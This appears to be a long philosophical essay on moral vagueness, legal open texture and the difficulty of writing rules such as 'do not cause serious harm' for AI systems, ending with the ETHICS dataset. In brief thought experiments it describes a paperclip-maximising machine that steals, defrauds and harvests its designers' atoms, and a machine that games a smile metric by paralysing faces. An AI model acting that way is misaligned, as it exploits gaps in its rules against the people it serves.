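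A supervaluationist can answer that the claim "there is a time when the party becomes wrong" is true because any way of making "wrong" exact would create a boundary, not because one already exists. This answer is consistent, but it gives "there is a time" a weaker meaning than people expect. A host who hears the claim will ask when his party becomes wrong, and the supervaluationist can't name the time or tell him that it is a fact nobody knows.

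### Could a survey settle a moral question?

Robust moral realists believe that moral truths are necessary and that moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world, regardless of how people think or talk about it. Schoenfield argues that if they are right and some moral questions are vague, the vagueness must be ontic. She argues for this by ruling out the semantic and epistemic accounts.

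She starts from a difference between morality and colour. Kidd's Orange Red is an apple that is neither clearly red nor clearly orange. Even apple enthusiasts don't agonise over which colour it is, whereas people do agonise over whether an act is permissible.

She then divides semantic accounts into two kinds, "shifty" and "rigid", according to whether a small change in how a community uses "permissible" can change what the word applies to. Suppose we call it impermissible for a parent in the park to look away from a child for 50 seconds, but a community called Liberal, otherwise very like ours, calls it permissible. On the shifty account, which allows such changes, both communities speak truly and only seem to disagree, because their words mean slightly different things.

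Schoenfield's main objection to the shifty account is based on a story about a pregnant woman called Cheryl. Cheryl and her partner are agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible when a linguistic anthropologist gives them a stack of surveys on how their community uses the word "permissible". The couple are expert philosophers of language, and they work through the data overnight. They find that the community's usage fits only those precisifications that allow the abortion, so they conclude that it is permissible and are relieved.

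On the shifty account, surveys could settle a moral question about abortion simply by showing what the moral word means. Schoenfield finds this absurd, especially for a realist. She thinks surveys might settle whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but are the wrong kind of evidence about abortion. A realist may still treat other people's moral opinions as testimony from people who might know better.

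The rigid account avoids this result, but then something other than everyday usage must fix the meaning of "permissible". One possibility is reference magnetism, the idea that some properties are so natural that words refer to them despite variations in usage. Another is conceptual role semantics, on which a moral word refers to whatever property best fits its role in practical reasoning. If exactly one property is the most natural or fits the role best, "permissible" is exact. If it is unsettled which property does so, and no change in usage could settle it, Schoenfield thinks speakers of a perfect language would face the same vagueness, which would make it ontic by Barnes's test.

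In her view, the epistemic account fails for a related reason. Williamson's explanation of why nobody can find the line depends on meanings shifting with usage, so Cheryl could again, in principle, get her answer from the anthropologist. Roy Sorensen argues instead that truths about borderline cases are unknowable because nothing in the world makes them true, so nothing connects them to a knower. That explanation suits contingent truths, which people learn through causal contact with the world, but realists take moral truths to be necessary and never thought people learned them that way.

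A third explanation, which Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor have some sympathy for, is that luck determines which exact property a vague word refers to, as in a lottery. The answer to Cheryl's question would then depend on the draw, and it is hard to see why that should motivate her to act. An epistemicist could also leave the ignorance unexplained, but then nothing would distinguish a borderline case from an ordinary unknown, such as the number of stars in the universe.

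Schoenfield does not defend ontic vagueness, which many philosophers find unintelligible. She accepts that they may instead take her argument as a reason to give up robust realism or to deny that morality is vague. She also admits that she may have overlooked an account outside the three families.

### Three ways to resist the argument

A critic can object that the story about Cheryl assumes what it needs to show. If the abortion really is a borderline case, the surveys will show that usage leaves both verdicts open, and Cheryl will be no closer to an answer.

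This is correct about real borderline cases, but it does not fully answer Schoenfield. In her story, the abortion was determinately permissible all along, and Cheryl was merely unsure of it. The objection holds if surveys could settle some agonising moral questions, even while leaving others open.

Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, defends a shifty account by denying that usage alone fixes meaning. Speakers contribute to what "permissible" means, but so do factors beyond their control, just as people contribute to global warming without controlling how far temperatures rise. Wen borrows a mechanism from Gareth Evans, who discussed how "Madagascar", once a name for part of the African mainland, became the name of the island, allegedly because Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors. Speakers keep adding descriptions to a shared stock of information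 about a word. Once that stock has changed enough, the word refers to something else, though nobody chose or predicted the change.

But Cheryl only needed to discover what "permissible" means, and she could do that without controlling its meaning. An anthropologist who studied the other factors that determine the meaning, along with usage, could still bring her an answer, and that answer would still come from facts about a word.

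Wen concedes that robust realists will probably find the account hard to accept. It suits minimal realists better, since they take "it is a fact that genocide is wrong" to mean no more than "genocide is wrong". Wen also gives up the principle that an act is either permissible or not. Supervaluationists usually keep this principle, as in the fourth row of the table, so Wen's version lacks one of supervaluationism's attractions.

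Sud gives a better reply, because he keeps robust realism and agrees with Schoenfield that the meaning of "wrong" does not shift. He relies on a version of conceptual role semantics. When people judge an act wrong, they go on to blame whoever did it, and "wrong" refers to whatever property makes this step most rational. The reference does not depend on which acts a community calls wrong, so the anthropologist's surveys are irrelevant, and a community with laxer habits would still mean the same thing by "wrong".

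The word "wrong" can still be vague. Suppose that cutting off a bystander's arm to save five people is wrong1 but not wrong2. Sud finds it incredible that blaming people for one kind of act should be determinately more rational than blaming them for the other. Either the two are equally rational, or "blame" and "rational" are themselves too vague to decide between them. Both possibilities place the vagueness in the language rather than in the exact properties.

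Schoenfield's argument against rigid accounts was meant to block this move, since a perfect language would inherit the same vagueness. Sud answers with two invented words, "elecuark" and "quarton". One refers to being an electron and the other to being a quark, but nobody has specified which is which. Claims that use these words are indeterminate, but that does not make electrons or quarks vague. Testing whether reality is vague requires a language in which each word definitely refers to one thing, even if nobody could speak it. A language with a separate term for each of wrong1, wrong2 and the rest would meet this requirement, and no claim in it would be indeterminate.

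To accept Sud's defence, a realist must believe in a great many exact moral properties that barely differ from one another. Either they are all fundamental, or they depend on a few fundamental moral properties that nobody has discovered yet. Sud admits that neither option may seem attractive, but he argues that any realist who wants a semantic account was already committed to one of them. He has shown that a word's meaning can be both fixed and vague even if the world itself is not vague. This defeats Schoenfield's argument by elimination, but it does little to make the existence of so many moral properties believable.

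### Vague properties or sharp ones

The large number of properties also matters to Constantinescu's argument against non-naturalism, the form of robust realism on which moral properties are real, independent of our minds and not reducible to natural properties such as causing pain. Non-naturalists must hold either that moral properties are vague or that they are sharp, and he argues that they cannot comfortably hold either view.

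If moral properties are vague, the non-naturalist has to explain what a vague property is. On one theory, speakers' conventions help determine which borderline cases have the property, which makes moral properties depend partly on people's minds. On another, a vague property covers an indefinite range of exact ones, as blue covers many shades. "Impermissible" would then amount to a long list of exact properties joined by "or", and would seem to reduce to them. Non-naturalists can reply that these exact properties are themselves moral and irreducible. Constantinescu calls this reply effective, but it leads them to the view that moral properties are ultimately sharp.

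A non-naturalist who holds that moral properties are sharp faces a problem on either account of vagueness. On the supervaluationist account, there are many slightly different kinds of permissibility, all irreducible, and the non-naturalist has little to say about why they exist. On the epistemic account, there is only one kind, and it has an exact boundary that people cannot locate.

Constantinescu's conclusion applies only to non-naturalism. Someone who identifies moral properties with natural ones can accept that moral properties reduce to a range of exact properties. His argument therefore doesn't show that moral claims lack truth values, even in clear cases.

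### Duties that nobody can know

An exact boundary that nobody can find seems out of place in ethics, because morality is supposed to guide action. Dougherty gives the example of a promise to be somewhere on time. If keeping the promise requires someone to take any taxi that costs less than $35.41, she should be able to decide to take one because of that requirement, which she cannot do if the requirement is unknowable.

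Constantinescu doubts that this would persuade a realist. People often act on beliefs that fall short of knowledge, and someone could believe that the limit is $35.41 and act accordingly. Most duties also lie far from any boundary, and unknowable facts near the boundary do not make these duties unknowable.

Constantinescu thinks the objection is stronger when it concerns justification instead of motivation. Abe, the psychotherapist, has promised the day to his family but goes out to help a patient in crisis. If he may stay for exactly four hours, or 1.44 × 10¹³ nanoseconds, he has a duty to leave by that instant, but he could never justify choosing it over the next nanosecond. Constantinescu holds that a real reason must be one the agent could use in a justification if he reasoned as well as possible. If even perfect reasoning would not reveal the boundary, the duty gives Abe no reason to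 act, which contradicts the non-naturalist's belief that moral facts always provide reasons.

Non-naturalists can also reply to this objection that if people know moral truths through rational intuition, perfect reasoning would perhaps include perfect moral discrimination. Constantinescu imagines Mia, who wakes up one morning with this ability and sees when each act stops being permissible. The duty would then be hidden from Abe but not from every possible reasoner. So the objection works against duties that are unknowable in principle, but not clearly against duties that are merely too fine for humans to detect.

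### Can a hair's breadth make a killing wrong?

Mia's ability raises another problem, because she would praise Abe for leaving one nanosecond before the limit and blame him for leaving one nanosecond after it. The philosopher Matthew Kramer argues that we should reject unknowable duties of this kind because they would make morality unfair. A robust realist will reply that people discover moral facts and cannot reject one for being unfair.

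So Constantinescu restates the complaint as a claim about how moral facts depend on natural ones. He proposes that two things cannot differ greatly in their moral properties unless they also differ greatly in the natural properties that the moral ones depend on. He compares this to a pencil, which cannot go from writing well to being rubbish because one of its atoms has changed slightly.

The complaint is strongest in a case of killing. Wen describes a series of cases in which many people find killing one person to save five impermissible, killing one to save a billion permissible, and killing one to save a thousand unclear. On the epistemic account, some exact number of lives saved separates the impermissible killings from the permissible ones. The steps can also be much smaller than one life, if each case slightly raises the chance that the last person will survive. A one-in-a-million change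 in that chance could then separate a permissible killing from an impermissible one.

A defender of the hidden line has a fairly good answer in Abe's case. Overstaying by a nanosecond may be wrong but barely blameworthy, so Mia should hardly change her tone. The answer is less convincing for killing, because an impermissible killing does not seem to be a trivial wrong. The defender can still point out that the reasons for and against killing are almost balanced near the line, so a killing just over the line has nearly as much justification as one just within it. But only the first victim would have been wronged, and it remains hard to believe that such a small difference could decide this.

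Constantinescu's general principle is more doubtful than the intuition about killing. Small differences sometimes have large effects, as when a single vote decides an election. The principle is more plausible for qualities that change gradually, and part of the dispute between the two sides is whether permissibility is one of them. Supervaluation does not entirely remove the problem either. On that account, too, it is super-true that some step in the series makes the killing permissible, although no particular step can be identified as the one that does.

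### Denying that the question is open

As Constantinescu reports, Ronald Dworkin explained apparent indeterminacy in ethics as ignorance or uncertainty, and insisted that there is always a fact about what we should do. An important part of his case is that someone who cannot decide a question is entitled to say that she is uncertain, but needs a further argument to claim that it has no right answer. On this view, the neighbours' inability to decide about 12.30 does not show that there is no right answer.

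This is a useful warning against calling every hard question borderline. But the party may still be borderline, because the case for vagueness there rests on the series of nearly identical parties and the implausibility of any one second making the difference, as well as on the neighbours' hesitation. If Dworkin is right about every party in the series, there must be a last permissible one. Constantinescu therefore finds it natural to read Dworkin as holding an epistemic account, which exposes him to the objections about hidden lines.

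Some moral theories would make Dworkin's position easier to defend. Schoenfield mentions a form of utilitarianism in which people must always produce as much pleasure as possible and amounts of pleasure are always exactly comparable. In such a theory, "permissible" has no borderline cases. But few people who are unsure about the party would accept both assumptions just to resolve their doubt.

### When moral judgements express attitudes

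Expressivists may seem to avoid the dispute. They hold that moral judgements serve to express attitudes, such as disapproval, and not to describe a moral part of reality. If reality has no moral part, there seems to be no need to ask whether that part has sharp boundaries.

Gamester argues that vagueness is also a problem for expressivists. On most theories of vagueness, sentences about borderline cases differ from sentences about clear cases with respect to truth, though the theories differ on how. Modern expressivists speak of moral truth, but they usually rely on deflationism, on which calling "lying is wrong" true is more or less just saying that lying is wrong. This makes it hard to describe how borderline cases differ from clear ones with respect to truth.

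Suppose an expressivist claims that "the noise is wrong" is neither true nor false. If it is not true, then by deflationism the noise is not wrong. But that means "the noise is wrong" is false, which she has just denied. Degrees of truth do not help either, because "it is half true that the noise is wrong" would mean that the noise is half wrong, which does not answer the neighbours' question of whether it is wrong at all.

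Expressivists have difficulty using any of the three standard accounts of vagueness. The epistemic account implies that there are moral truths a speaker could never know. Expressivists tend to explain "I may be mistaken about this" in terms of what the speaker would think if she were better informed or more coherent, which allows for moral truths she does not know but not obviously for truths she could never know. The ontic account begins with moral features of the world, which expressivists do not assume. The semantic account begins with the sets of acts that "wrong" might apply to, whereas expressivists explain the word by the attitude it expresses.

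Gamester's solution is to ask what someone must think to regard a moral question as indeterminate. They must be uncertain of the answer and also think that the question resists inquiry, meaning that no investigation would resolve it. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because people are uncertain about many questions that they think have definite answers. Gamester proposes to understand all moral indeterminacy as this resistance to inquiry, and argues that expressivists can use the idea to recover several of the rival views about truth in borderline cases.

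The proposal fits the way people speak when they give up on a question because there is nothing more to find out. But it needs a broad notion of inquiry, because whether a dead general acted cruelly may depend on a lost order, and the loss of the order does not make "cruel" vague. The proposal also has to allow for Regina, the example from Sud's other paper, *Vagueness, Normativity, and Inescapable Questions*, who can sensibly go on asking whether to keep her promise or help a stranger. Her question falls in the middle of a sorites series, but she does not yet regard it as indeterminate because she has not concluded that inquiry is useless.

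### What a better-informed judge could resolve

On all of these accounts, a judge cannot resolve a real borderline case by collecting more ordinary facts, because a case is borderline only if doubt remains when all such facts are known. More information can still show that a case was never borderline, as when the neighbours learn that the host had promised to stop at midnight.

On the epistemic account, there is a further fact that a sufficiently powerful judge might know. Wen reports that John Hawthorne, who defends an epistemic account of moral vagueness, accepts that an omniscient being could know where the lines fall. Such a judge could answer yes or no about every party, as Mia could, but a human judge could not, however long she studied the case. On Dworkin's position, too, every case has a right answer for a judge to look for, although she may never find it.

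If the ontic account is correct, an omniscient judge would do no better than the neighbours at deciding whether the noise at 12.30 is wrong, because there is no verdict to discover. She would know that the matter is unsettled. Expressivists reach a similar result by appealing to resistance to inquiry. If further inquiry resolved the question, that would show that it had never been indeterminate, and that anyone who thought it was had given up too early.

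On the semantic account, a judge who knew everything about the party and about how people use "wrong" would know that the usage leaves the case open. The judge could then only choose how to use the word, and people are not always free to make that choice. The residents can change what they owe one another by agreeing that noise must stop at midnight, but Cheryl and her partner cannot make an abortion permissible by agreeing to call it permissible. Constantinescu notes that trying to settle such cases by stipulation often shows confusion about the concept, because the reasons on both sides remain as strong as before.

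## Can written rules settle borderline cases?

When the residents agree that parties must stop at midnight, they settle a borderline case by making a rule. The rule works well because they only had to decide the hour. Most moral rules have to cover cases that differ in many ways at once. Legal philosophers have long studied how written rules apply to such cases, and their standard example is a rule about a park.

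### The clear core and the doubtful edge

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the English legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagines a law against taking a vehicle into a public park. The law plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart says that a word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. Each debatable case shares some features with the standard one and lacks others. A bicycle, for example, has wheels and carries a person but has no engine.

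Hart thinks there must be a core, because otherwise lawmakers could not tell anyone what they wanted to forbid. The penumbra is equally unavoidable, and it limits what can be settled by logic. From "no vehicles may enter" and "a car is a vehicle", a judge can deduce that cars must stay out. Before she can apply the rule to roller skates, she has to decide whether they are vehicles. Hart concludes that someone has to take responsibility for that decision, because there may be good reasons for it but it cannot be deduced from the rule. A program that only makes deductions can likewise apply the rule to skates only after someone has decided how to classify them.

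The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought Hart put too much weight on the meaning of single words. Suppose some residents want to put a military truck in perfect working order in the park as a war memorial. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, but that Fuller thought it unclear whether the rule should keep it out. He even thought it unclear whether the truck was a vehicle for the purposes of this rule, because that depended on what the rule was for.

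The truck is a more serious challenge than the roller skates because the word "vehicle" seems to cover it. A defender of Hart could say that the truck does break the rule and that the council should make an exception. Either way, a park keeper who considers only the word "vehicle" will turn the memorial away. A more exact definition would help him with skates but not with the truck, because he already knows that a truck is a vehicle.

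### Cases that nobody foresaw

A rule can also fail because something happens that its writers never imagined. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for the way words can leave such cases undecided. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his example of an animal that looks, feels and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" so far does not settle whether the animal is a very strange cat or a new species.

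Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because it already has borderline cases, and he thought more accurate rules could remove them. Shapiro and Roberts illustrate this with "tall", which speakers could agree to apply to men of at least 1.835 metres. Rules can't remove open texture in this way, because nobody knows in advance where doubt will arise. The philosopher Kit Fine draws roughly the same distinction, between words that have borderline cases and words that could have them. If everyone had either a full head of hair or none, "bald" would have no borderline cases, but it could still have some.

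Shapiro and Roberts take a more realistic example, "mother", from a dictionary of philosophy. People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Technology has since made it possible for these to be different women, and the old use of "mother" does not determine which one it refers to. Speakers can choose one of them, use the word in two senses, or coin terms such as "gestational mother", but only once they have thought of the case.

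Hart later wrote of the "open texture of law", citing Waismann. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) argues that the two men were discussing different things. Waismann was attacking the theory that a statement's meaning is the method of verifying it, while Hart was explaining why courts have to fill gaps in the law. Thornton blames some of the confusion on the translation, because Waismann's German phrase means "porosity of concepts" and "open texture" doesn't mention concepts. Hart's own examples support the distinction. Roller skates were familiar in 1958, so they are an ordinary borderline case of "vehicle", whereas a delivery robot would have been closer to what Waismann had in mind.

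*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The cat example does seem to mix them. Whether the visitor can be certain that the animal will never grow huge is a question about knowledge, and whether a huge one would still be a cat is a question about meaning. The question about meaning is enough to cause trouble for someone writing a rule, because a rule may have no borderline cases when it is written and acquire some later.

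### Why a rule cannot supply its own interpretation

The council could add more rules to help the park keeper. Suppose it defines a vehicle as anything on wheels that carries a person. That clearly bans bicycles and skates, but it also bans wheelchairs and prams. So the council makes an exception for mobility aids and anything designed to carry small children. The keeper now has to decide whether an electric scooter is a mobility aid when the rider has a bad knee, and whether a cargo bike with a toddler seat falls under the exception.

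In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explains why this does not end. Rules for interpreting other rules also contain general terms that need interpretation, so they can reduce the uncertainty but cannot eliminate it. The council's additions did settle the cases of the ordinary bicycle, the wheelchair and the pram.

In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) make the stronger claim that any rule is open to an infinite, or at least unspecifiable, number of interpretations, including some that its writers would hate. They base this on a principle they take from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application.

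If this meant that every interpretation was as good as every other, Hart's core would disappear, and "no vehicles" would not even forbid cars. In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) attributes a less extreme view to Wittgenstein, that a community's continuing practice, not the text of the rule, fixes what the rule means in a new case. Visitors to the park understand the sign because they learned "vehicle" from other people and know what parks are for. On this view, the rule has a core for anyone who shares the practice, but it is an open question how much of the practice a machine shares.

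Computers can apply rules without interpreting them when a person has already done the interpreting. A thermostat that switches off the heating above 20 degrees does not need to share a practice with anyone, because someone has decided that "warm enough" means 20 degrees at the place where the sensor hangs. Designers who want a machine to follow the rule "do not cause serious harm" must likewise decide what counts as serious harm, with more at stake.

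### Three ways to make "serious harm" usable

A written rule might use a number to define a vague term. Suppose an employer's safety software counts an injury as serious if staff records show that it kept someone off work for more than seven days. A porter with a mildly sprained ankle stays at home for ten days because his job involves lifting, so the software counts the sprain as serious. A clerk permanently loses the hearing in one ear but returns to her desk after two days, so the software counts her injury as minor. The software is wrong about both injuries, even though neither is a borderline case.

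No threshold classifies both injuries correctly, because any number of days low enough to include the clerk's two-day absence also includes the porter's ten-day one. The midnight rule avoided this problem because the parties differed only in the hour they stopped. Here, the number of days absent only loosely tracks the severity of the injury. The designers could add other measurements, such as the cost of treatment and the degree of permanent disability, but they would then have to decide how much weight to give each.

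The threshold also has an open texture. If its writers assumed that people work at a workplace, they had no reason to consider an employee who breaks her leg and answers emails from her hospital bed the next morning. The number seven is still exact, but it is unclear whether she has been off work.

The designers might instead list the harms that the machine must not cause, such as broken bones, burns, poisoning and blackmail. Badea and Artus describe how such lists fail to cover every harm, using Nick Bostrom's story of a machine whose goal is to collect as many paperclips as possible. The machine begins by stealing paperclips or tricking people out of them, so its designers forbid theft and fraud. It then turns to methods they did not foresee, such as using the designers' own atoms as raw material.

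A list of forbidden harms can miss some even when the machine is not superintelligent. A list written for photo-editing software twenty years ago might have included forged documents and threats, but probably not a realistic nude image that a pupil makes of a classmate in seconds from an ordinary school photograph. The designers can add this harm once they know about it, but by then there are victims. They can also end the list with "and similar harms", which would cover the image but leave the software to work out what is similar. Lists can also forbid too much. A robot that may never break bones could not assist a surgeon who has to cut through the breastbone to reach the heart.

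A definition is meant to cover new cases without naming each one. Suppose we define serious harm as "significant and lasting damage to a person's physical or mental wellbeing". This handles the porter and the clerk better than the threshold did, and the fake image better than the list did. But imagine a man asks an AI system to help him write a letter ending his engagement. His fiancée will probably be miserable for months. It is unclear whether that is damage to her wellbeing or ordinary unhappiness, and whether a few months counts as "lasting". Two designers who disagree about whether the letter causes serious harm will probably disagree about these words too. As Waismann remarked about attempts to define "analytic", a definition is vague if the terms it uses are vague.

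The designers could replace the vague words in the definition with exact ones, but that brings back the problem with thresholds. Badea and Artus cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a machine that is meant to make people happy and measures happiness by smiles. Smiling is far easier to check than happiness, but it is a different thing, so the machine might paralyse everyone's face into a grin.

The three methods are still useful. A threshold works well where the quantity closely tracks the harm, as with the dose of a known poison. A list deals quickly with harms that recur, and a definition can at least make clear that damage to property does not count. Combining them leaves designers with fewer doubtful cases, but some will remain, and the exact parts of the rule will also get some clear cases wrong. This raises the question of whether designers should want an exact rule at all.

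### What vague rules are good for

People who want precise rules usually appeal to the rule of law, the ideal that settled laws, rather than the wishes of officials, should govern people. Joseph Raz argues that this requires laws that can guide people's behaviour. A host who knows that music must stop at midnight can plan her party. She also has fair warning, which matters if she could be fined. And a police officer who dislikes her has little room to treat her differently from her neighbours, because anyone with a clock can check whether he applied the rule correctly.

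As Silk (2019) reports in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott defends vague laws. He accepts that vagueness sometimes leaves judges with disputes that the law does not resolve, and that this looks like a degree of arbitrary government. But he observes that vague laws are an important part of every legal system, so he revises the ideal of the rule of law. On his account, officials respect this ideal if they keep to the reason for the law, even where its words leave them a choice.

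Endicott discusses the law against careless driving, which a motorist can break by driving on bald tyres. A legislature could make "bald" exact by setting a minimum tread depth, which is sensible for tyres. But people also drive carelessly by reading messages or speeding in fog, and no set of measurements covers everything they might do. If exact rules replaced the vague one entirely, some careless drivers would escape and some careful ones would be punished, much as the seven-day rule missed the clerk and caught the porter.

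Scott Soames, whose argument Silk also discusses, values vague laws because they delegate decisions. Lawmakers may disagree about hard cases or lack the facts to decide them, and vague wording leaves those cases to officials who will know more. Suppose two towns ban vehicles from their parks, one to reduce pollution and the other because crowded paths have led to accidents. Only the second town has a good reason to keep out skateboards, so officials who consider the purpose of the law can reach different verdicts from the same words.

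Exact lines also encourage people to go right up to them. A host who knows that noise is allowed until midnight may turn the music up at 11.55, and someone who wants to misuse a machine can aim just below a published threshold. A vague duty to be considerate gives them no exact limit to exploit, but it also gives honest people less guidance, which harms those whose conduct is close to the line.

The legal case for vagueness does not automatically apply to machines. Delegation makes sense if the later decision-maker has more information and is accountable for the result. A judge usually hears both sides and gives reasons, and a higher court can correct her. A program that decides in a fraction of a second whether to delete a message may have less information about the people involved than its designers assumed, and the sender may have nobody to appeal to. Vague wording is easier to justify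 when people can see and reverse the machine's doubtful decisions.

### Do theories of vagueness favour different designs?

The three accounts of vagueness locate it in our knowledge, in the world or in our language. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that each account has a counterpart in how people approach AI. They pair each with a normative standard and the kind of feedback its followers want designers to collect.

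| Source of vagueness | Standard | Preferred feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Our knowledge | There is a correct ranking of the options, though we may not know it | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour |
| The world | Human values are plural and no single scheme captures them | Refusal of unsuitable systems |
| Our language | Concepts are fuzzy and communities define them differently | Equitable outcomes for different groups |

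The first pairing, between the epistemic account of vagueness and preference learning, is appealing because both assume that there is something to discover. In preference learning, a system observes what people choose and infers a numerical measure of what they want. Dobbe and colleagues write that, on the epistemic account, more information may help to reveal where a boundary lies. But Williamson's version of that account makes the boundary unknowable, so those who accept it have particular reason not to expect that observing the neighbours will reveal the second at which a party becomes wrong, and the pairing fits ordinary ignorance better than vagueness.

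The link between worldly vagueness and refusal is even weaker. Some critics of facial recognition compare it with plutonium and want nobody to use it, but they can think this because they find its harms perfectly clear. A person can also believe in many incommensurable values without believing that any of them is vague. Dobbe and colleagues illustrate the third account, which places vagueness in language, with Persians, Romans and Greeks who confidently draw the line for "heap" in different places. If each community drew an exact line, none of them would have a borderline case, and they would just mean different things by the word.

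Silk gives a more general reason to doubt such pairings. Soames had argued that the epistemic account cannot explain why the two towns reach different verdicts on the skateboard. He reasoned that if "vehicle" has a hidden boundary, officials in both towns should ask which side the skateboard most probably falls on, and they should reach the same answer. Silk replies that the lawmakers' purpose may help determine where the boundary lies, so evidence about the purpose is also evidence about the boundary.

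He adds that a legal system could accept hidden boundaries and still permit judges to decide unknowable cases either way. Someone who thinks that ordinary usage leaves "vehicle" unsettled could still hold that courts must treat the word as precise and not appeal to moral considerations. A theory of vagueness explains why a case is borderline, but what an official should do about the case depends on a further norm, which needs a separate justification.

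The same applies to designers. An engineer who believes in a hidden boundary may still consult the public or refuse to build the system, and one who thinks moral language is unsettled may still collect preferences. So the pairings do not follow logically. They are more believable as a description of how people tend to think, and Dobbe and colleagues do say that people derived these standards unreflectively. They also use "vagueness" broadly, to mean a lack of shared categories for establishing whether a system is safe, which includes disagreements about clear cases. Their main recommendation, that developers should keep channels open for affected people to object, does not depend on the pairings.

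### Values from outside the rules

Badea and Artus argue that if a rule needs interpretation and more rules cannot complete it, values outside the rules must guide the interpreter. Their example is the flying wedge, a tactic that players invented in early American football. The team linked arms in a V in front of the player with the ball and charged down the pitch. No rule forbade this and it was very effective, but it was dangerous and dull to watch, so it had to be outlawed. The rules did not mention skill or flair, but people used these values to judge that the tactic was against the spirit of the game. They had perhaps not realised how much they cared about these values until the wedge appeared.

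Badea and Artus doubt that adding the values to the rules would solve the problem, because players would have to interpret an instruction to play artistically, as they would any other rule. They therefore want machines to learn to interpret rules in line with values, partly by being shown instead of told, and ultimately to develop something like a virtuous character. They also propose that the danger grows with a machine's power to affect the world. An unexpected way of planning medical treatment might harm people, unlike an unexpected strategy within a game of Go.

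The football example supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. It shows that the written rules lacked some important values, not that writing those values down would have been pointless. A preamble stating that the game should reward skill and protect players from injury would have helped a referee a good deal in judging the flying wedge, though less in judging a tactic that was slightly dangerous and quite skilful. Like Hart's rules of interpretation, written values can reduce uncertainty but not eliminate it.

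Values also have borderline cases. A machine that understood what parks are for would admit Fuller's memorial, and one that understood happiness would not paralyse anyone's face. These cases are clear, although a literal reading gets them wrong. The midnight party is different, because the neighbours understand consideration as well as anyone does and are still unsure. Good values can correct a rule whose wording leads to a bad result, but they do not guarantee a verdict when the case is borderline under the values themselves.

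Li is more pessimistic about machines. He lists "normative open texture" among the features that make some computer-based tasks hard to automate, and gives the example of a researcher deciding whether her project has made "reasonable progress" under the terms of a grant. He argues that AI needs operational definitions, which are hard to give for concepts like fairness. This objection was strong against programs that worked only with thresholds and lists, but it is weaker against language models, which can respond to the words "reasonable progress" without anyone first converting them into a number.

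Li could reply that a plausible response may not be reliable. But in a borderline case the researcher has no determinate answer to find either, so her verdict is no more correct than the machine's. She may still differ from the machine in that she can answer for her verdict to the people who gave her the money. Li treats this need for an accountable person as a separate feature, and it seems a better reason to keep people in charge of borderline cases than open texture alone.

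### Written documents for language models

Companies now govern language models partly through long documents in ordinary prose, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Both combine some firm prohibitions with guidance that requires judgement. A company can write "serious harm" in such a document without choosing a number of days, because the model has learned how people use the word "harm" from vast amounts of human writing. This gives the model some of the background knowledge that visitors use to interpret the sign in the park.

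The background helps most with clear cases. Suppose one rule in the document is that a model must not help anyone cause serious harm. The rule plainly applies when a user writes that he wants to poison his flatmate and asks how much of a common painkiller would do it, and plainly does not when a parent asks for the dose printed on the packet. But a user may ask what amount is dangerous and give no reason. Careful readers who understand every word of the rule in the same way will still reach different verdicts, because some will think of parents and nurses who need to know and others will think of someone in despair.

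The writers could add the rule's purpose. If it exists to prevent poisonings, that would support refusing in some cases, but preventing poisonings is also a reason to tell a worried parent what amount is dangerous. The writers could also say how likely a bad motive must be before the model refuses, but they would have to use either a vague phrase, such as "a substantial risk", or a percentage that the model has no good way to estimate from a single question.

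Courts have dealt with similar problems for centuries, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on legal scholarship about how judges interpret statutes and how legislatures keep control of the agencies that apply them. Some of these methods should also work for AI. A company can tell a model to read exceptions narrowly, or collect the cases its document left open and revise the wording, as a legislature amends a law. Hart's caution about rules of interpretation still applies, since a model told to read an exception narrowly has to judge how narrowly.

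A company can also test its wording by giving several models or people the same clause and cases. Where their verdicts differ, the clause may be unclear, or the case may be borderline under any reasonable wording. Rewriting the clause may produce agreement, but agreement is a poor guide to whether the new wording is right. For example, every reader would apply the seven-day rule in the same way and classify the clerk's deafness as a minor injury.

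## What do systems trained on human judgements learn about borderline cases?

Developers who cannot write a satisfactory rule for "wrong" can let a model learn the word from examples. They write or collect many cases and ask people for verdicts. They merge the verdicts on each case into one label, fit a model to the labels and score it on cases not used in training. At any of these steps, a borderline case can drop out of the data or come to look like a clear one.

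### How borderline cases disappear

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples built to test whether language models could predict widely shared moral judgements. The researchers deliberately removed unclear cases. For the part on everyday morality, paid workers wrote short scenarios in which the narrator does something either clearly wrong or not clearly wrong. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers threw out those with low agreement.

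Longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of the voters agreed. A post about the midnight party would be dropped if 55 of 100 voters called the party wrong, while posts about the 8 pm and 3 am parties would probably be kept.

The wording of the question also affects what models learn about borderline acts. Models trained on ETHICS had to predict whether the narrator *clearly* should not have acted as described. A borderline act is not clearly wrong, so it belongs in the same class as a harmless act such as watering the plants. The filter kept most borderline acts out of ETHICS, but a developer who asked the same question without a filter would teach a model to treat borderline and harmless acts alike.

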